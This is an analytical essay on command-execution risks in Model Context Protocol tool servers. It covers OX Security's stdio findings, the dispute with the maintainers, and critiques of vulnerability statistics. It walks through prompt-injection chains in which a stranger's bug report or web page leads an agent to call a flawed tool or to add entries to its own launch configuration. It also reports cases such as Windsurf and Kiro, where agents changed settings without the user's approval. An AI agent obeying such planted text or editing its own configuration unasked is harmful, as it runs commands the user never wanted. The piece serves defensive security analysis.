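Letta offers a hosted platform for building agents with memory and also publishes the software as open source. A logged-in user can connect an agent to a tool server. The page for this offered two connection types, Streamable HTTP and an older web method called SSE. Both connect to remote servers, so neither requires Letta to start a program.

OX's researchers read the source code and found that the back end accepted stdio as a third connection type. They entered an ordinary web connection, pressed the "Test connection" button, and intercepted the request before it left their computer. They then changed the connection type to stdio, added a launch command, and sent the request on to Letta's production server, which ran the command.

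OX describes this as a simulated man-in-the-middle attack, which is misleading. In a man-in-the-middle attack, someone intercepts traffic between two other parties. Here the attackers edited their own request, which anyone with an account can do using free tools. A web form can limit the values it offers, but only a check on the server can reject other values, and Letta's server had no such check for stdio.

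Letta has since fixed the flaw in its hosted platform, but the advisory still lists every version of the open-source software as affected. The flaw has no CVE number, although the same flaw in DocsGPT, a similar platform, received one.

Both sides can cite this case. A single line of code rejecting stdio on the hosted service would have stopped the attack, and only Letta knew that its service didn't need stdio. OX could answer that Letta would have had another chance to notice the problem if the kit had refused to start programs until a developer turned that feature on. However, people who run Letta on their own computers may have good reason to use stdio. If the same code serves them and the hosted platform, the developers might have turned the feature on for everyone.

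### What OX asked Anthropic to change

OX proposed that developers write the permitted launch commands in advance and let users choose from that list, or that the kits require an explicit setting, `allow_unsafe_command_execution=True`, before running anything else. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads OX's research team, told bdtechtalks that the kits could combine the two by blocking arbitrary commands unless a developer sets the flag.

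With a preset list, a user sends a label such as "notes", and the product looks up the command its developer wrote for that label. An attacker can then choose only among commands the developer has already approved. This restriction is a minor drawback for a hosted service but a significant one for a desktop chat program, because people use such programs to add servers the developer has never heard of.

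OX's own example shows a problem with the flag, because it sets the flag on the fixed command `python myapp.py`, which is the safe case. A function that receives the text `python` has no way to check whether a developer wrote it or a stranger sent it. If every caller has to set the flag, people will soon copy it without thinking. The flag would be more useful if it were required only for commands outside a preset list. Reviewers could then search a project for the flag to find the places that need attention.

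The flag also has to be set in the application's own code, where outsiders can't change it. The LangChain code that Cantina reproduces passes every field of a stdio configuration to the function that starts the server. If the flag were one of those fields, an attacker who supplied the configuration could also supply the flag. llmist's *MCP Security* describes a small client library that does store the flag this way. The library starts a server only if the program is on a list of eight or the server's description contains `trust: true`. This protects a developer who writes the description, but not one who accepts all of it from a web request.

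OX's full report proposes more changes, and flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* lists four of its proposals, including a default blocklist of high-risk programs and signed manifests for marketplace entries. According to CSO Online, the blocklist would include `sh`, `bash`, `curl` and `rm`. The blocklist is probably the weakest of the proposals, because tool servers commonly start through `python`, `node` or `npx`. All three are on llmist's list, and each can run whatever code its arguments specify.

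OX says that Anthropic could protect every product with "a single protocol-level change", but most of these proposals would change the kits rather than the protocol. The launch configuration stays with the client and never appears in a protocol message. Changes to the kits would not protect a client whose developers wrote their own code to start servers.

### From the first report to publication

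OX began its research in November 2025. Tom's Hardware notes that in December, Anthropic gave the protocol it had created to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Anthropic was therefore no longer the protocol's sole owner when OX contacted the company on 7 January 2026.

Nine days later, Anthropic changed the project's security policy to advise developers to use stdio adapters with caution, according to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*. OX's researchers said, "This change didn't fix anything." Meanwhile, they sent more than 30 reports to projects across the ecosystem. One project, LangFlow, did not acknowledge a January report until March. OX told Anthropic that it intended to publish, and Anthropic did not object.

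Most of what is known about Anthropic's answer comes from OX. VentureBeat found that Anthropic's only word on the record was "expected", and the company did not reply to VentureBeat's questions. flyingpenguin reproduces a longer answer from OX's report, in which Anthropic calls the behavior an explicit part of how stdio servers work and says that "this design does represent a secure default".

ITPro prints a different reply, in which Anthropic rejects the report because the user has to approve "the file change". That makes sense for a coding agent that edits its own configuration, but not for the kit, which has no file change to approve. Anthropic was probably answering a report about a particular product, so the two replies should be read as separate arguments.

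### The maintainers' case

The maintainers do not dispute that the STDIO transport can run any program on the local machine. Cantina quotes notes from their meeting of 31 March 2026 that read "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution." They argue that the transport has to start local programs because that is its purpose. FastMCP's maintainers gave OX the same answer.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that the kit defends neither the client nor the server against the other, because a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". If a client starts a hostile program, that program can do anything the user can, even if the kit carefully inspected the command that started it.

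A client has to start a program and exchange messages with it to find out whether it supports the protocol, which also answers OX's complaint that the error arrives too late. Correct replies would be little evidence that the program is safe, since a malicious program can send them too. A client could check a program against a signed list before starting it, but somebody would have to maintain the list and decide what belongs on it.

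Even over stdio, the policy still covers injection bugs in the official kits and escapes from a sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted code). It also covers faulty kit code that an attacker can reach through a remote transport. In OX's attacks, an outsider who is neither the client nor the server can tell an honest client what to start because a product accepts the instruction. The maintainers think the attacker crosses the boundary in that product and that the problem should be fixed there. LangChain told OX that the application's author must validate untrusted input.

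The best outside defence of this position is *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”* by Ben Hirschberg (2026), co-founder of the security company ARMO. He points out that developers' computers are full of files whose contents become commands. Jupyter, a program for interactive computing, has used a format almost identical to the launch configuration since about 2015. It looks in certain folders for files that contain a list of arguments, and runs that list as a command when the user starts a session. Git runs scripts in its hooks folder, and the package manager npm runs post-install commands that packages specify.

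Hirschberg uses a Git flaw from 2024 to distinguish a vulnerability from intended behavior. A hostile repository could write a script into the hooks folder while a user was copying the repository, and Git would then run the script. The flaw, which received a severity score of 9.0, was that a stranger could write to the folder, and nobody asked for Git to stop running hooks.

Hirschberg also ranks these mechanisms by the check an attacker's file must pass before it runs. He places the protocol in the middle because its users must approve each server and restart the client. But those checks come from Claude Desktop and Cursor, the two products he names, not from the kit. A web service built on the kit has no approval step unless its developers add one, so the ranking hardly applies to GPT Researcher or Letta.

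People usually quote the Model Context Protocol's guidance for its statement that stdio is not inherently vulnerable, but the guidance then describes a setup in which stdio can turn a web attack into control of the whole computer. Some clients run in a browser and rely on a separate local program, called a proxy, to start servers. An attacker who gets a script to run in the client's web page can steal the token that identifies the client to the proxy. The attacker can then ask the proxy to start a program, and the proxy can't distinguish that request from a real one. The guidance recommends isolating the programs that a proxy starts and requiring extra authorisation for dangerous commands, but makes neither compulsory.

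### Showing the command and asking first

The maintainers had tightened the rules for launch commands before OX began its research. In July 2025, Den Delimarsky, now one of the protocol's two lead maintainers, wrote SEP-1024, a proposal about one-click installation, in which the user clicks a link containing a launch configuration and the client adds the server. Delimarsky warned in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (2025) that clients could run the embedded command without showing it to the user.

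The proposal, whose status is final, requires a client with this feature to show the exact command with all its arguments and warn that running it may be dangerous. The client must not proceed unless the user actively approves. Visual Studio Code and Cursor already had dialogs of this kind. The official guidance now contains the same requirements. It also recommends, but does not require, that clients highlight suspicious commands and run servers in a sandbox.

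Delimarsky acknowledges that users may approve a malicious command anyway, that attackers can make one look legitimate, and that clients may implement the dialog badly. Users also can't always judge a command by seeing it in full. If it uses `npx` to fetch and run a package, they see the package's name but not what the package will do.

The more serious limit for most of OX's cases is that the rule assumes the person who approves the command also owns the computer. On Letta's platform, the user was the attacker and the computer belonged to Letta, so a dialog would only have let the attacker approve their own command. The same is true of every product that runs launch commands on a server for its users, and those products account for most of the twelve CVEs. SEP-1024 is a sensible rule for programs on a laptop, but it can't settle the dispute over hosted services.

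### Two flaws with one name

OX calls its finding command injection, a term also used for the flaw in `find_file`. The label fits both, since MITRE's catalogue covers them under CWE-78, but they need different fixes.

| | Handler flaw | Attacker-chosen launch command |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | One argument of a tool | The program and all its arguments |
| When the command runs | During a tool call | Before any tool server exists |
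| Which program starts it | The tool server | The client, or a product acting as one |
| Effect of an argument list | Stops the injection | None, since the kit already uses one |
| Main repair | Keep data out of the shell string | Keep strangers out of the launch configuration |

Coverage of OX's report often confuses starting a server with sending it messages. Dumbris (2026) writes in *Anthropic Said It's 'Expected Behavior.'* that any process able to write to the stdio pipe can inject commands for the operating system to run. The pipe carries protocol messages to a server that has already started, and the transport does not run them as commands. A message could cause injection only if the server's handler had its own flaw. Readers could draw the same wrong conclusion from VentureBeat's statement that the transport "executes any operating system command it receives."

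llmist's documentation makes a different mistake by describing CVE-2026-30623 as a flaw in four official kits. OX's advisory assigns that number to LiteLLM, which has fixed it. A reader who relied on llmist could conclude that the CVE system had accepted OX's view of the kits.

OX also blurs the distinction between handler flaws and problems with how clients start servers. Its advisory attributes five earlier CVEs to the same core issue. One of them, CVE-2025-54994, is the handler flaw in the starter template that reports which program is using a port. OX may have included it because the template's name contains "stdio", but changing how clients start servers would not have fixed the flaw.

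Abderrahmane Smimite, whose team maintains a tool server for the compliance software CISO Assistant, describes OX's bug as a host that starts whatever an attacker-controlled configuration specifies, and checks the team's own server code separately. Anyone who counts flaws needs to make the same distinction, because a total for "command injection" may include products that contain no faulty tool handler.

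### Whether an unsafe default is a vulnerability

The two sides largely agree about what happens on the machine but disagree about whether an easily misused interface is itself vulnerable or only the products that misuse it are.

CVE practice so far favours the maintainers, since each of OX's twelve CVE numbers is for a product that accepted a command from someone it should not have trusted. Applying the word "vulnerability" to these products rather than to the stdio transport also seems more useful, because a user who reads that LiteLLM is vulnerable can install the fixed version, whereas the transport is designed to run programs and has no fixed version to install.

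OX replies that the same failure in so many products can't be a series of individual mistakes. Carter Rees, an executive at the software company Reputation, told VentureBeat that the failure becomes "a distributed failure mode" when many independent implementations reproduce it. OX's list of earlier cases includes MCP Inspector, the project's own debugging tool. If the people who wrote the trust boundary could make this mistake, some other developers probably will too.

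Nobody knows how often developers get this wrong. OX sent more than 30 reports, and flyingpenguin mentions more than 32,000 repositories that depend on the code. Dividing the first number by the second wouldn't give an error rate, because OX tested only some products and many of the rest may never accept a launch command from outside. The figure of 150 million downloads is even less informative. flyingpenguin gives 73 million for the Python kit, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, a total of 152 million. LiteLLM and FastMCP both depend on the kit, so a person who installs either may be counted twice, and most people who download a package don't expose it to strangers.

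Several vendors on OX's list of rejected reports also have a reasonable defence. They told OX that their product exists to let users run code, or that it does so inside a sandbox. OX accepts that a sandbox keeps an attacker away from other users' data, but objects that the attacker could still use the vendor's computing power to mine cryptocurrency. That would cost the vendor money, but it is much less serious than the complete takeover in OX's headline.

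The other disagreement is over who should be responsible for safety. OX told ITPro that "Developers are not security engineers" and that tens of thousands of them can't be expected to each discover the danger on their own. The maintainers can change the kits once for everyone, but they can't know which inputs a particular product should trust, and any restriction they add also affects developers who use the feature correctly.

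A compulsory preset list of commands would take away something that desktop users need. Requiring a flag for commands outside such a list would add only one line of code, and might make a careless developer stop and think. Python's `shell=True` is a similar flag. The first version of `find_file` set it anyway, so a flag clearly doesn't prevent every mistake, but it does make the mistake easy to find in a review. The maintainers' argument that stdio must be able to start any program is a good reason to reject the compulsory list, but not much of a reason to reject the flag.

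### Changes up to December 2026

VentureBeat reported that LiteLLM, DocsGPT and Bisheng had released fixes by 1 May 2026, but it found no change to how the protocol's official kits start servers. Upsonic kept the feature and added a warning.

The July 2026 specification kept stdio as a standard transport. The August 2026 security guidance includes no preset list of commands or unsafe flag. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) restates the project's four priorities from March: transport evolution and scalability, communication between agents, governance, and readiness for large companies.

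The project's security group lists the isolation of stdio processes as a topic it shares with the transports group, and leaves hardening guides for particular applications to the makers of those applications, according to Model Context Protocol. The maintainers had planned another specification release for December 2026, but the Model Context Protocol roadmap now gives a target of 30 March 2027.

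## The view that the agent itself opens the way

Without an agent, the flaw in `find_file` would be nearly harmless on Maria's laptop, because over stdio only Maria could exploit it. A stranger couldn't use the ten-line script in place of an agent without first getting it onto the laptop.

An agent can pass a stranger's text to a tool, because what it reads affects the arguments it writes. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic MCP Server Flaws Lead to Code Execution, Data Exposure*, the company that found the flaws in Anthropic's Git server says that anyone who can influence what an AI reads can "trigger MCP tool calls with attacker-controlled arguments." On this view, agents have made command injection, an old flaw, more serious, and fixing the flaw removes only part of the risk.

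### From a bug report to a shell

Suppose Maria asks her agent to read a public bug report and find the file it mentions, but the report's writer has included instructions for the agent. Five things must happen in order for the writer to run a command on her laptop through the original `find_file`.

| Stage | What the attacker needs | What can stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The agent opens the attacker's text and receives it intact | The agent reads only trusted sources, or the tool returns a number or a short summary |
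| Obeying | The model treats the text as a task | The model treats it as information, or warns the user |
| Choosing a tool | The flawed tool is available and the model selects it | The tool is missing, the model prefers a similar one, or the user refuses the call |
| Writing the argument | The value fits the schema and the model copies it unchanged | The schema rejects it, or the model tidies it |
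| Running the handler | The handler puts the value into a shell string | The handler uses an argument list or an adequate check |

There is good evidence that hostile text reaches the model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, sampled 177 tools from 20 popular servers, including servers for web search, browser control and GitHub. In controlled tests, they confirmed that 95 of the tools could bring an outsider's instructions to the model. The true number may be higher, because they left out tools they couldn't test safely. Of the 143 tools flagged by their analysis that they examined more closely, 132 passed on outside text without any filtering. These figures don't describe tool servers in general, because all 20 servers read outside data.

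Zhang and colleagues call the 95 tools vulnerable, which is a strong word for a tool that does what its users want when it fetches a GitHub issue and returns its text. The label also doesn't mean that a model would obey the text. The researchers left that out of their definition because whether a model would obey varies so much with the wording and the model.

*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) argues that prompt injection is particularly dangerous with this protocol because agents often treat retrieved content as an authoritative part of their task. The attacker doesn't have to defeat any access control, because the agent already has permission to use its tools and the injected text only changes what it uses them for. This is a reason to expect some attacks to work, but not an estimate of how many.

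Choosing which tool to target can be hard, because an attacker who writes on a public page usually doesn't know which servers a reader's agent has connected. The attacker has to guess or aim at a popular server. But even if the whole chain worked against only one agent in 200, a page read by 10,000 agents would still lead to the command running on about 50 computers.

### A tap on a simulated phone

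The tool server ios-simulator-mcp lets an agent operate the iPhone simulator, which developers use to test apps on a Mac. The server's `ui_tap` tool taps a point on the simulated screen. GitHub's *iOS Simulator MCP Command Injection allowed via exec API* (2025) describes a command injection in that tool, CVE-2025-52573, which the security researcher Liran Tal disclosed.

The tool takes two screen coordinates, an identifier for the simulator and the length of the press. Its handler inserts them into this line and has a shell run it:

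```
idb ui tap --udid ${actualUdid} ${durationArg} ${x} ${y} --json
```

Here `idb` is the program that controls the simulator, and JavaScript replaces each `${...}` with a value before the shell reads the line. Only the identifier and the duration, which are strings, can carry a second command, because the code excerpt in the advisory declares the coordinates as numbers. The advisory nonetheless describes all four arguments as dangerous. A press duration is naturally a number too, so the code's author could have prevented injection through it by declaring it as one. The identifier would still have needed a safer way to reach `idb`.

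An attacker would need a target who uses this server, and might reach one through a bug report about the app under test. The model would then have to tap the screen unnecessarily and enter a shell command in place of the tap's duration. NIST's *CVE-2025-52573 Detail* nevertheless names prompt injection as a way to exploit the flaw. Neither record describes a case where a page or a bug report led an agent to do this.

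The advisory cites an earlier demonstration by the security company Snyk. In it, a user asks the code editor Cursor for information about a software library and attaches a harmless second command to the library's name. A tool server then pastes the whole name into an npm command. This covers the later stages of the chain, from choosing a tool to running the shell command. But the user typed the injected text into the chat, so the demonstration doesn't establish that Cursor would have acted on the same text from a stranger.

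GitHub rated the simulator flaw as moderate. It classed the attack as local, difficult and dependent on something the user does, which seems fair. "Local" on this scale includes attacks through a malicious document that the victim opens, so the attacker need not be near the computer. GitHub also assumed no loss of confidentiality, which is harder to defend because an injected command runs under the developer's account and can read the developer's files. Changing the confidentiality rating to "high" would raise the score from 6.0 to 6.7, which is still moderate. Version 1.3.3 of the server fixed the flaw.

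The flaws in Anthropic's Git server are a second disclosed case. Yarden Porat, a researcher at Cyata, told The Hacker News (2026) that the hostile text could be in a README (the introductory file of a software project), an issue description or a web page. According to Cyata, the attack worked on the server in any configuration, while attacks found earlier had needed particular settings.

Command injection lets an attacker do more than most of those Git flaws did. When an agent reads a secret file through Git, the contents go into the model's context, and the attacker still needs a way to get them out. A single command injected through `ui_tap` could both read the file and send it to the attacker.

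### An agent that edits its own launch configuration

Hostile text can also cause a command to run without a flawed handler, though the model must still read and follow the text. Coding agents write files, and a launch configuration is usually a file. If an agent adds an entry to it, the client may start whatever program the entry names.

Windsurf is a clear example of this route, and the only product to receive a CVE from OX Security's research on it. In the attack OX published, the victim visits the attacker's website and copies a prompt that looks legitimate. When Windsurf contacts the site, the site sends it different content from what the victim saw, including hidden instructions. Windsurf then adds an entry to its launch configuration without first showing the user the change, and immediately starts the supposed server, which runs the attacker's command.

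INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30615* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a severity score of 8.0. OX Security calls it critical, a label that the standard scale reserves for scores of 9.0 and above. OX's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* also describes the attack as "zero-click", even though the victim has visited a website and copied a prompt. INCIBE says more carefully that the command runs without *further* interaction once Windsurf processes the hostile page, which leaves open whether the attack needs the copied prompt.

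OX Security found that four other coding tools, Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot, asked the user for at least one approval before the agent could edit the file. Their makers therefore didn't accept the behaviour as a vulnerability. OX objects that the user may approve the edit without knowing its contents or purpose.

OX Security gives conflicting accounts of whether Cursor is open to zero-click attacks. The page offering its full report lists both Cursor and Windsurf, while its main announcement names Windsurf as the only editor open to them. The announcement matches the detailed advisory, so the report page is probably wrong.

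Even a poor approval dialog is useful, because it gives the user a chance to notice that a request to fix a bug has become a change to the editor's settings. It would be much more useful if it displayed the new command. SEP-1024 requires this for one-click installation, but an agent can get the same result by editing the settings file directly.

Researchers at the security company Cymulate found a similar problem in Kiro, Amazon's AI code editor. *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor*, by Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, reports that Kiro's agent could change a project's settings without approval, including a file of commands that the editor runs when somebody opens the project. Kiro asked users only once whether they trusted a project folder, and a prompt injection could come at any time afterwards. Amazon rated the flaw's severity 8.8 and changed Kiro to require approval before the agent edits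 such files.

The settings file in Kiro has nothing to do with the Model Context Protocol, so this attack would have worked even if the protocol's maintainers had adopted every change that OX wanted. In both Kiro and Windsurf, the agent could write, unasked, to a file whose contents another part of the program would run. This is fairly strong evidence that some of the fault lies with the agent.

A company can also protect one of its products and leave another exposed. Kalendarov and colleagues found that Cursor's command-line tool could create executable files without asking the user, which Cursor's editor could not do in the same way. Cursor closed their report as informative after eight days.

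### How well models filter hostile arguments

A model might detect a hostile value and refuse to send it. Agents often alter such values, as Sun and colleagues found with lanhu-mcp and context-sync.

This may come more from habit than from caution. When the model restored the project number in a lanhu-mcp address, it could have been writing the kind of address it had seen most often. The behavior protects the server whatever its cause, but nobody designed it as a security check, and a developer can't know in advance which values it will catch.

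Repeated attempts also overcame the agent's resistance. In VIPER-MCP, one language model writes requests that contain a hostile value, and another plays the agent. Monitoring code inside the tool server records whether the value reaches the dangerous call. The system revises the request if the agent chose the wrong tool, and revises the value if the agent chose the right tool but changed the value.

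Sun and colleagues then tried five models in both roles, on 130 servers with known flaws. The flaws included command injection, path traversal and server-side request forgery. The table gives the lowest and highest number of servers on which an attack succeeded, depending on which model played the agent.

| Model that wrote the attacks | Successful attacks across the five agents |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83 to 88 of 130 |
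| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 to 80 |
| GLM-4-32B | 71 to 75 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20 to 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 to 2 |

The results varied greatly with the model that wrote the attacks but little with the model that played the agent. The last row reflects Claude Haiku 4.5's refusal to write the attacks, so it isn't evidence that the model is a safer agent. When Claude Haiku 4.5 played the agent and GPT-5.4-mini wrote the attacks, they succeeded on 83 servers, only five fewer than with the most permissive agent.

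Many of the failures on the remaining 40-odd servers must have come from weaker attacks or weaker judging of them, rather than from an agent blocking the attack, because the system succeeded on 120 of the same 130 servers when the larger GPT-5.4 filled every role. That higher figure overstates how well the system works, since 67 of the servers were included because VIPER-MCP had already broken them.

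An outside test gave a much lower rate. In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) ran VIPER-MCP on 273 servers to compare it with their own tool. Its code analysis flagged 48 of them, and its agent completed an attack on 11. On one server, the attack failed because the agent sent a harmless example web address instead of a hostile one. Some of the 48 may have been false alarms, so 11 out of 48 isn't a success rate against flawed servers. Still, it suggests that getting a hostile value past an agent is less reliable than the results on the 130 servers imply.

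These experiments have a more basic limit as evidence about Maria's bug report, because VIPER-MCP gives the attacker's text to the agent as its prompt. The model is therefore following what looks like its user's request, and the test doesn't show whether it would obey text that it found while doing something else. A model might be poor at filtering arguments and still be good at ignoring instructions in web pages. The five models were also small or openly available, and none was among the strongest of late 2026.

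An attacker can't see into Maria's laptop, but could still benefit from monitoring inside the server if it is open source. The attacker can install a copy, test attacks against it, and publish only the version that works. Maria's agent would then face only that version, with none of the failed attempts that might have warned her.

### A tool call that the model only had to repeat

A model calls a tool by writing the tool's name and arguments in an agreed format. The agent framework, the software that connects the model to its tools, looks for that format in the model's output and carries out the call. Text in the right form therefore becomes an instruction, much as a shell runs the text after a semicolon as a new command.

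Ananto and colleagues exploited this by giving a model the full text of a tool call and asking it to repeat the text. They report that the call went through in six frameworks: LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework, Google's Agent Development Kit, AutoGen, Strands and CrewAI.

The paper includes a conversation from LangGraph using the small, eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. One of the model's tools was a mock missile launcher that only returned a fixed list. The model had instructions to decline anything dangerous. It declined the first request but also printed the requested call as ordinary text, which LangGraph ignored. On a second request, it issued a real call with exactly the argument the researchers had supplied. LangGraph ran the call immediately, before the model wrote that it couldn't help.

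A refusal in the chat window therefore doesn't prove that nothing ran. The conversation is otherwise modest evidence, because the model is small and, by late 2026, old. The request also came from the user, whom most products allow to use the tools anyway, so the conversation doesn't show that a bug report could achieve the same thing.

Ananto and colleagues' conclusion is stronger than the experiment because it doesn't depend on how often the trick works. A framework can check that a call has the right form, but the call doesn't identify who wrote its contents. When a value reaches `find_file`, the handler can't determine whether it originally came from Maria, the model or a stranger's bug report. The handler has to treat every argument as hostile because some of them may be.

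They apply the same reasoning to their own tests of tool servers. They send a hostile value straight to the tool instead of persuading a model to produce it, and consider later how it could be delivered. They suspect that many tools depend on the model to clean up input, without their developers having decided that it should. The simulator server fits that description, since its handler works well as long as the model writes a sensible duration.

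### Whether the agent is only a new carrier

Someone who holds the coding-error view can accept all of this and reply that the agent is just another route for hostile text. Programs have always received such text from trusted sources. A photo program may open a file with a strange name because the user downloaded it, and nobody calls the user the vulnerability. The repaired `find_file` treats `report.txt; id` as the name of a missing file, whoever wrote it.

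For command injection, this reply is right. If the `ui_tap` handler had passed its values to `idb` as a list, no bug report could have turned a press duration into a second command, however easily the model was misled. This fix also doesn't depend on solving prompt injection first. *ToFu* also supports the reply, since under the coding-error view, the fix is to write handlers that treat their arguments as hostile. A stranger can reach a flaw in a local server because of the agent, but the fix is the same as it would be without one.

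The reply does not cover tools that are meant to run commands. Ananto and colleagues describe a server whose tool runs AppleScript, the scripting language built into the Mac. When they ran VIPER-MCP against it, the agent had the tool read a system file through a shell command. VIPER-MCP counted this as a successful attack, although its creators exclude tools of this kind from their definition of a vulnerability. The *ToFu* system ran the same tool successfully more than 2,000 times and raised no alarm, because running scripts is the tool's documented purpose.

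*ToFu* is right that the code needs no repair. But if a web page had prompted the call, the owner of the Mac would have suffered the same harm as from a command injection. Whether the call is an attack depends on who wanted it. The handler can detect a command attached to a file name, but it can't distinguish Maria's `id` from a stranger's, because the text is the same.

The same is true of an agent that is allowed to write files. Even if the tool that adds an entry to a launch configuration has no flaws, and the path and contents are valid, the entry can name a program that the user never wanted.

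A command injection in a harmless-looking tool like `find_file` can be useful to an attacker even when the session also offers `run_command`, because people treat the two tools differently. A careful user may insist on approving every shell command but let the agent look up files or tap a simulated screen without asking. The injection then lets the attacker run shell commands without the user's approval. Fixing the handler restores that protection. For users who let their agents run shell commands unattended, the fix removes one route, but the attacker can still use `run_command` directly.

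## Where the figure of 43 percent comes from and what it can mean

The benefit of repairing every handler depends on how many servers have the flaw. The most quoted figure is that 43% of tool servers are open to command injection. It comes from *MCP Servers* (2025), a blog post by Alessio Dalla Piazza, the founder and chief technology officer of the security-testing company Equixly. Equixly published it in March, when the protocol was four months old.

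Equixly spent about a month testing "some of the most popular MCP server implementations" and found command injection in 43% of them. Another 30% were open to server-side request forgery and 22% to path traversal, and the last 5% had other problems. As an example of command injection, Dalla Piazza shows code from a popular server in which an attacker could put shell characters into the values of a dictionary named `notification_info`. The post also includes a short script that tests every tool on a server for the same flaw.

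It does not include the number of servers, their names, how Equixly chose them or what counted as a flaw. The missing definition matters because the script would also flag tools like `run_command`. Equixly doesn't say whether it used the script for the survey or whether it excluded such tools.

### Four percentages that add up to 100

The four figures add up to exactly 100, which is odd for shares of servers. A server with two kinds of flaw raises the total, and a server with none lowers it. The total would be 100 only if these effects happened to cancel out, or if every tested server had exactly one kind of flaw.

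Shares of flaws, by contrast, add up to 100% apart from rounding, because each flaw has one type. The list also appears under the heading "Vulnerability Distribution" and ends with a category for miscellaneous problems, as a breakdown of a total usually does. Equixly may therefore have found that 43% of the *flaws* were command injections and reported this as a share of the servers.

That is an inference, and the wording of the post is against it, since every line of the list describes servers. But the difference matters. Suppose a tester examines 50 servers and finds 37 flaws:

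| Type of flaw | Flaws found | Share of flaws | Servers affected | Share of servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 16 | 43% | 12 | 24% |
| Server-side request forgery | 11 | 30% | 10 | 20% |
| Path traversal | 8 | 22% | 7 | 14% |
| Other | 2 | 5% | 2 | 4% |

The shares of flaws match Equixly's percentages, and 37 is the smallest number of flaws that can produce all four after rounding. Everything about the servers is invented. In this example, 24% of servers have a command injection, but if the same 12 servers had come from a sample of 20, the share would be 60%, and in a sample of 500 it would be 2.4%. The share of flaws would be 43% each time. If Equixly counted flaws, the share of servers with a command injection could be well below 43% or well above it.

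The percentages could also total 100 if Equixly put each vulnerable server into one category according to its most serious flaw. The list would then describe servers, as the text says, but it would have no category for servers without a flaw. Either every popular server Equixly tested was vulnerable, or the percentages leave out the ones that passed. For example, if 40 out of 100 servers were vulnerable and command injection was the most serious flaw in 43% of those, that would be about 17 servers in 100.

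If the 43% were a share of flaws, it would be unremarkable. Shi and colleagues found that command injection made up 51% of the disclosed server flaws they collected. Their collection differs more from Equixly's figures on server-side request forgery, which accounts for 6% of the former and 30% of the latter. That difference is weak evidence either way, because testers who send requests to running servers may well find a different mix of flaws from the one in public records.

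The closest thing to a clarification came almost a year later, when Gorgiev and Dalla Piazza (2026) wrote in *How MCP servers challenge traditional API security models* that "43% of the tested servers" contained command injection flaws. Dalla Piazza wrote the original post and presumably knows what the company counted, so this supports the share-of-servers reading. However, the article only summarises the old results. It doesn't give the number of servers, and it omits the 5% for other problems, so its readers can't see that the original figures added up to 100.

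The figure still seems a little more likely to be a share of flaws. That reading explains the total, the heading and the miscellaneous category, and the only mistake it implies is a careless phrase in a short blog post. Equixly could settle the question by publishing its counts.

### If the figure does describe servers

Taking the text at its word, the next problem is the size of the sample. For a random sample of n servers, the usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval around 43% is:

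```
0.43 ± 1.96 × √(0.43 × 0.57 / n)
```

If researchers drew many random samples and calculated a 95% confidence interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. For a figure of 43%, the interval runs from 21% to 65% with 20 servers and from 29% to 57% with 50. These sample sizes are only illustrative, since no whole number of servers out of 20 or 50 comes to 43%.

If Equixly rounded its four percentages correctly, it tested at least 37 servers, because no smaller number can produce all four. If it tested 37 and found command injection in 16, the interval would be 27% to 59%. Equixly would have needed about 380 servers to know the share to within five percentage points, which is a lot to test and report on in a month.

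The formula also assumes a random sample, but Equixly tested popular servers, and a larger sample chosen the same way would not have corrected for that. Popular servers might have fewer flaws because more people read their code, or more flaws because they have more tools. TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You*, an analysis of 9,695 servers, found that popularity is not a reliable sign of security, so it is hard to say whether testing popular servers raised or lowered the figure.

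Even a perfect sample from March 2025 would describe only the servers that existed then. Most of the servers in use in late 2026 were probably written later.

### What the developers replied

Equixly reported its findings to the developers. It says that 30% acknowledged the problem and released fixes, 45% called the risk "theoretical" or "acceptable", and 25% did not respond. These figures also add up to 100, but here that is expected because each team gave one kind of response. The smallest number of teams that fits these percentages is 20, of which six would have released a fix, nine dismissed the risk and five not responded.

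The fixes are the best evidence in the post, because a maintainer who changes the code after a report evidently agrees that something was wrong with it. But Equixly doesn't break the responses down by type of flaw, so the fixes may have been for path traversal or server-side request forgery rather than command injection. It also lists no CVE numbers that outsiders could use to look up the flaws.

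Dalla Piazza compares the answer given by the 45% to handing a monkey a gun and then saying that the monkey isn't to blame. Some of these teams were probably wrong. The developer of a stdio server could easily have reasoned that only the user can call it, and forgotten that the user's agent reads text from strangers. Others may have had a good answer, for example that their tool exists to run commands. Dalla Piazza replies that anyone can call a tool server, with or without a language model, but this isn't true of stdio servers. Without the reports and the replies, nobody can tell how many of the teams were right.

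It is hard to tell why the remaining 25% did not respond, because they had little time. If Equixly tested the servers in the month before its post, some teams may have had only a few days to answer. The 30% is best read as the share of teams that released a fix within a few weeks, and some of the others may have released one later.

The post shows that command injection was present in several popular tool servers in early 2025, and that a small company could find it without much trouble. The flaw was probably not rare among the servers Equixly tested, since either reading of the figures implies at least 16 instances. The post was a useful warning at the time, but it did not measure how common the flaw was across all tool servers.

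### How the number travelled

Others soon used it as one. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* (July 2025), a post that promotes the company's own tools for running servers in containers, presents its statistics as the result of "a comprehensive analysis of thousands of MCP servers". It gives the 43% figure twice, first for flaws in OAuth, a standard that lets one program use another on a person's behalf, and then for command injection, where Docker writes that "independent assessments confirm" it. Docker names no source for either, but both are almost certainly Equixly's number, so the second does not confirm the first.

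In the same paragraph, Docker cites a study by Backslash Security that found "dozens of instances" of arbitrary command execution among thousands of public servers, which would be a few per cent at most. The two studies may have counted different things, but the gap was a good reason to ask how many servers the 43% was based on.

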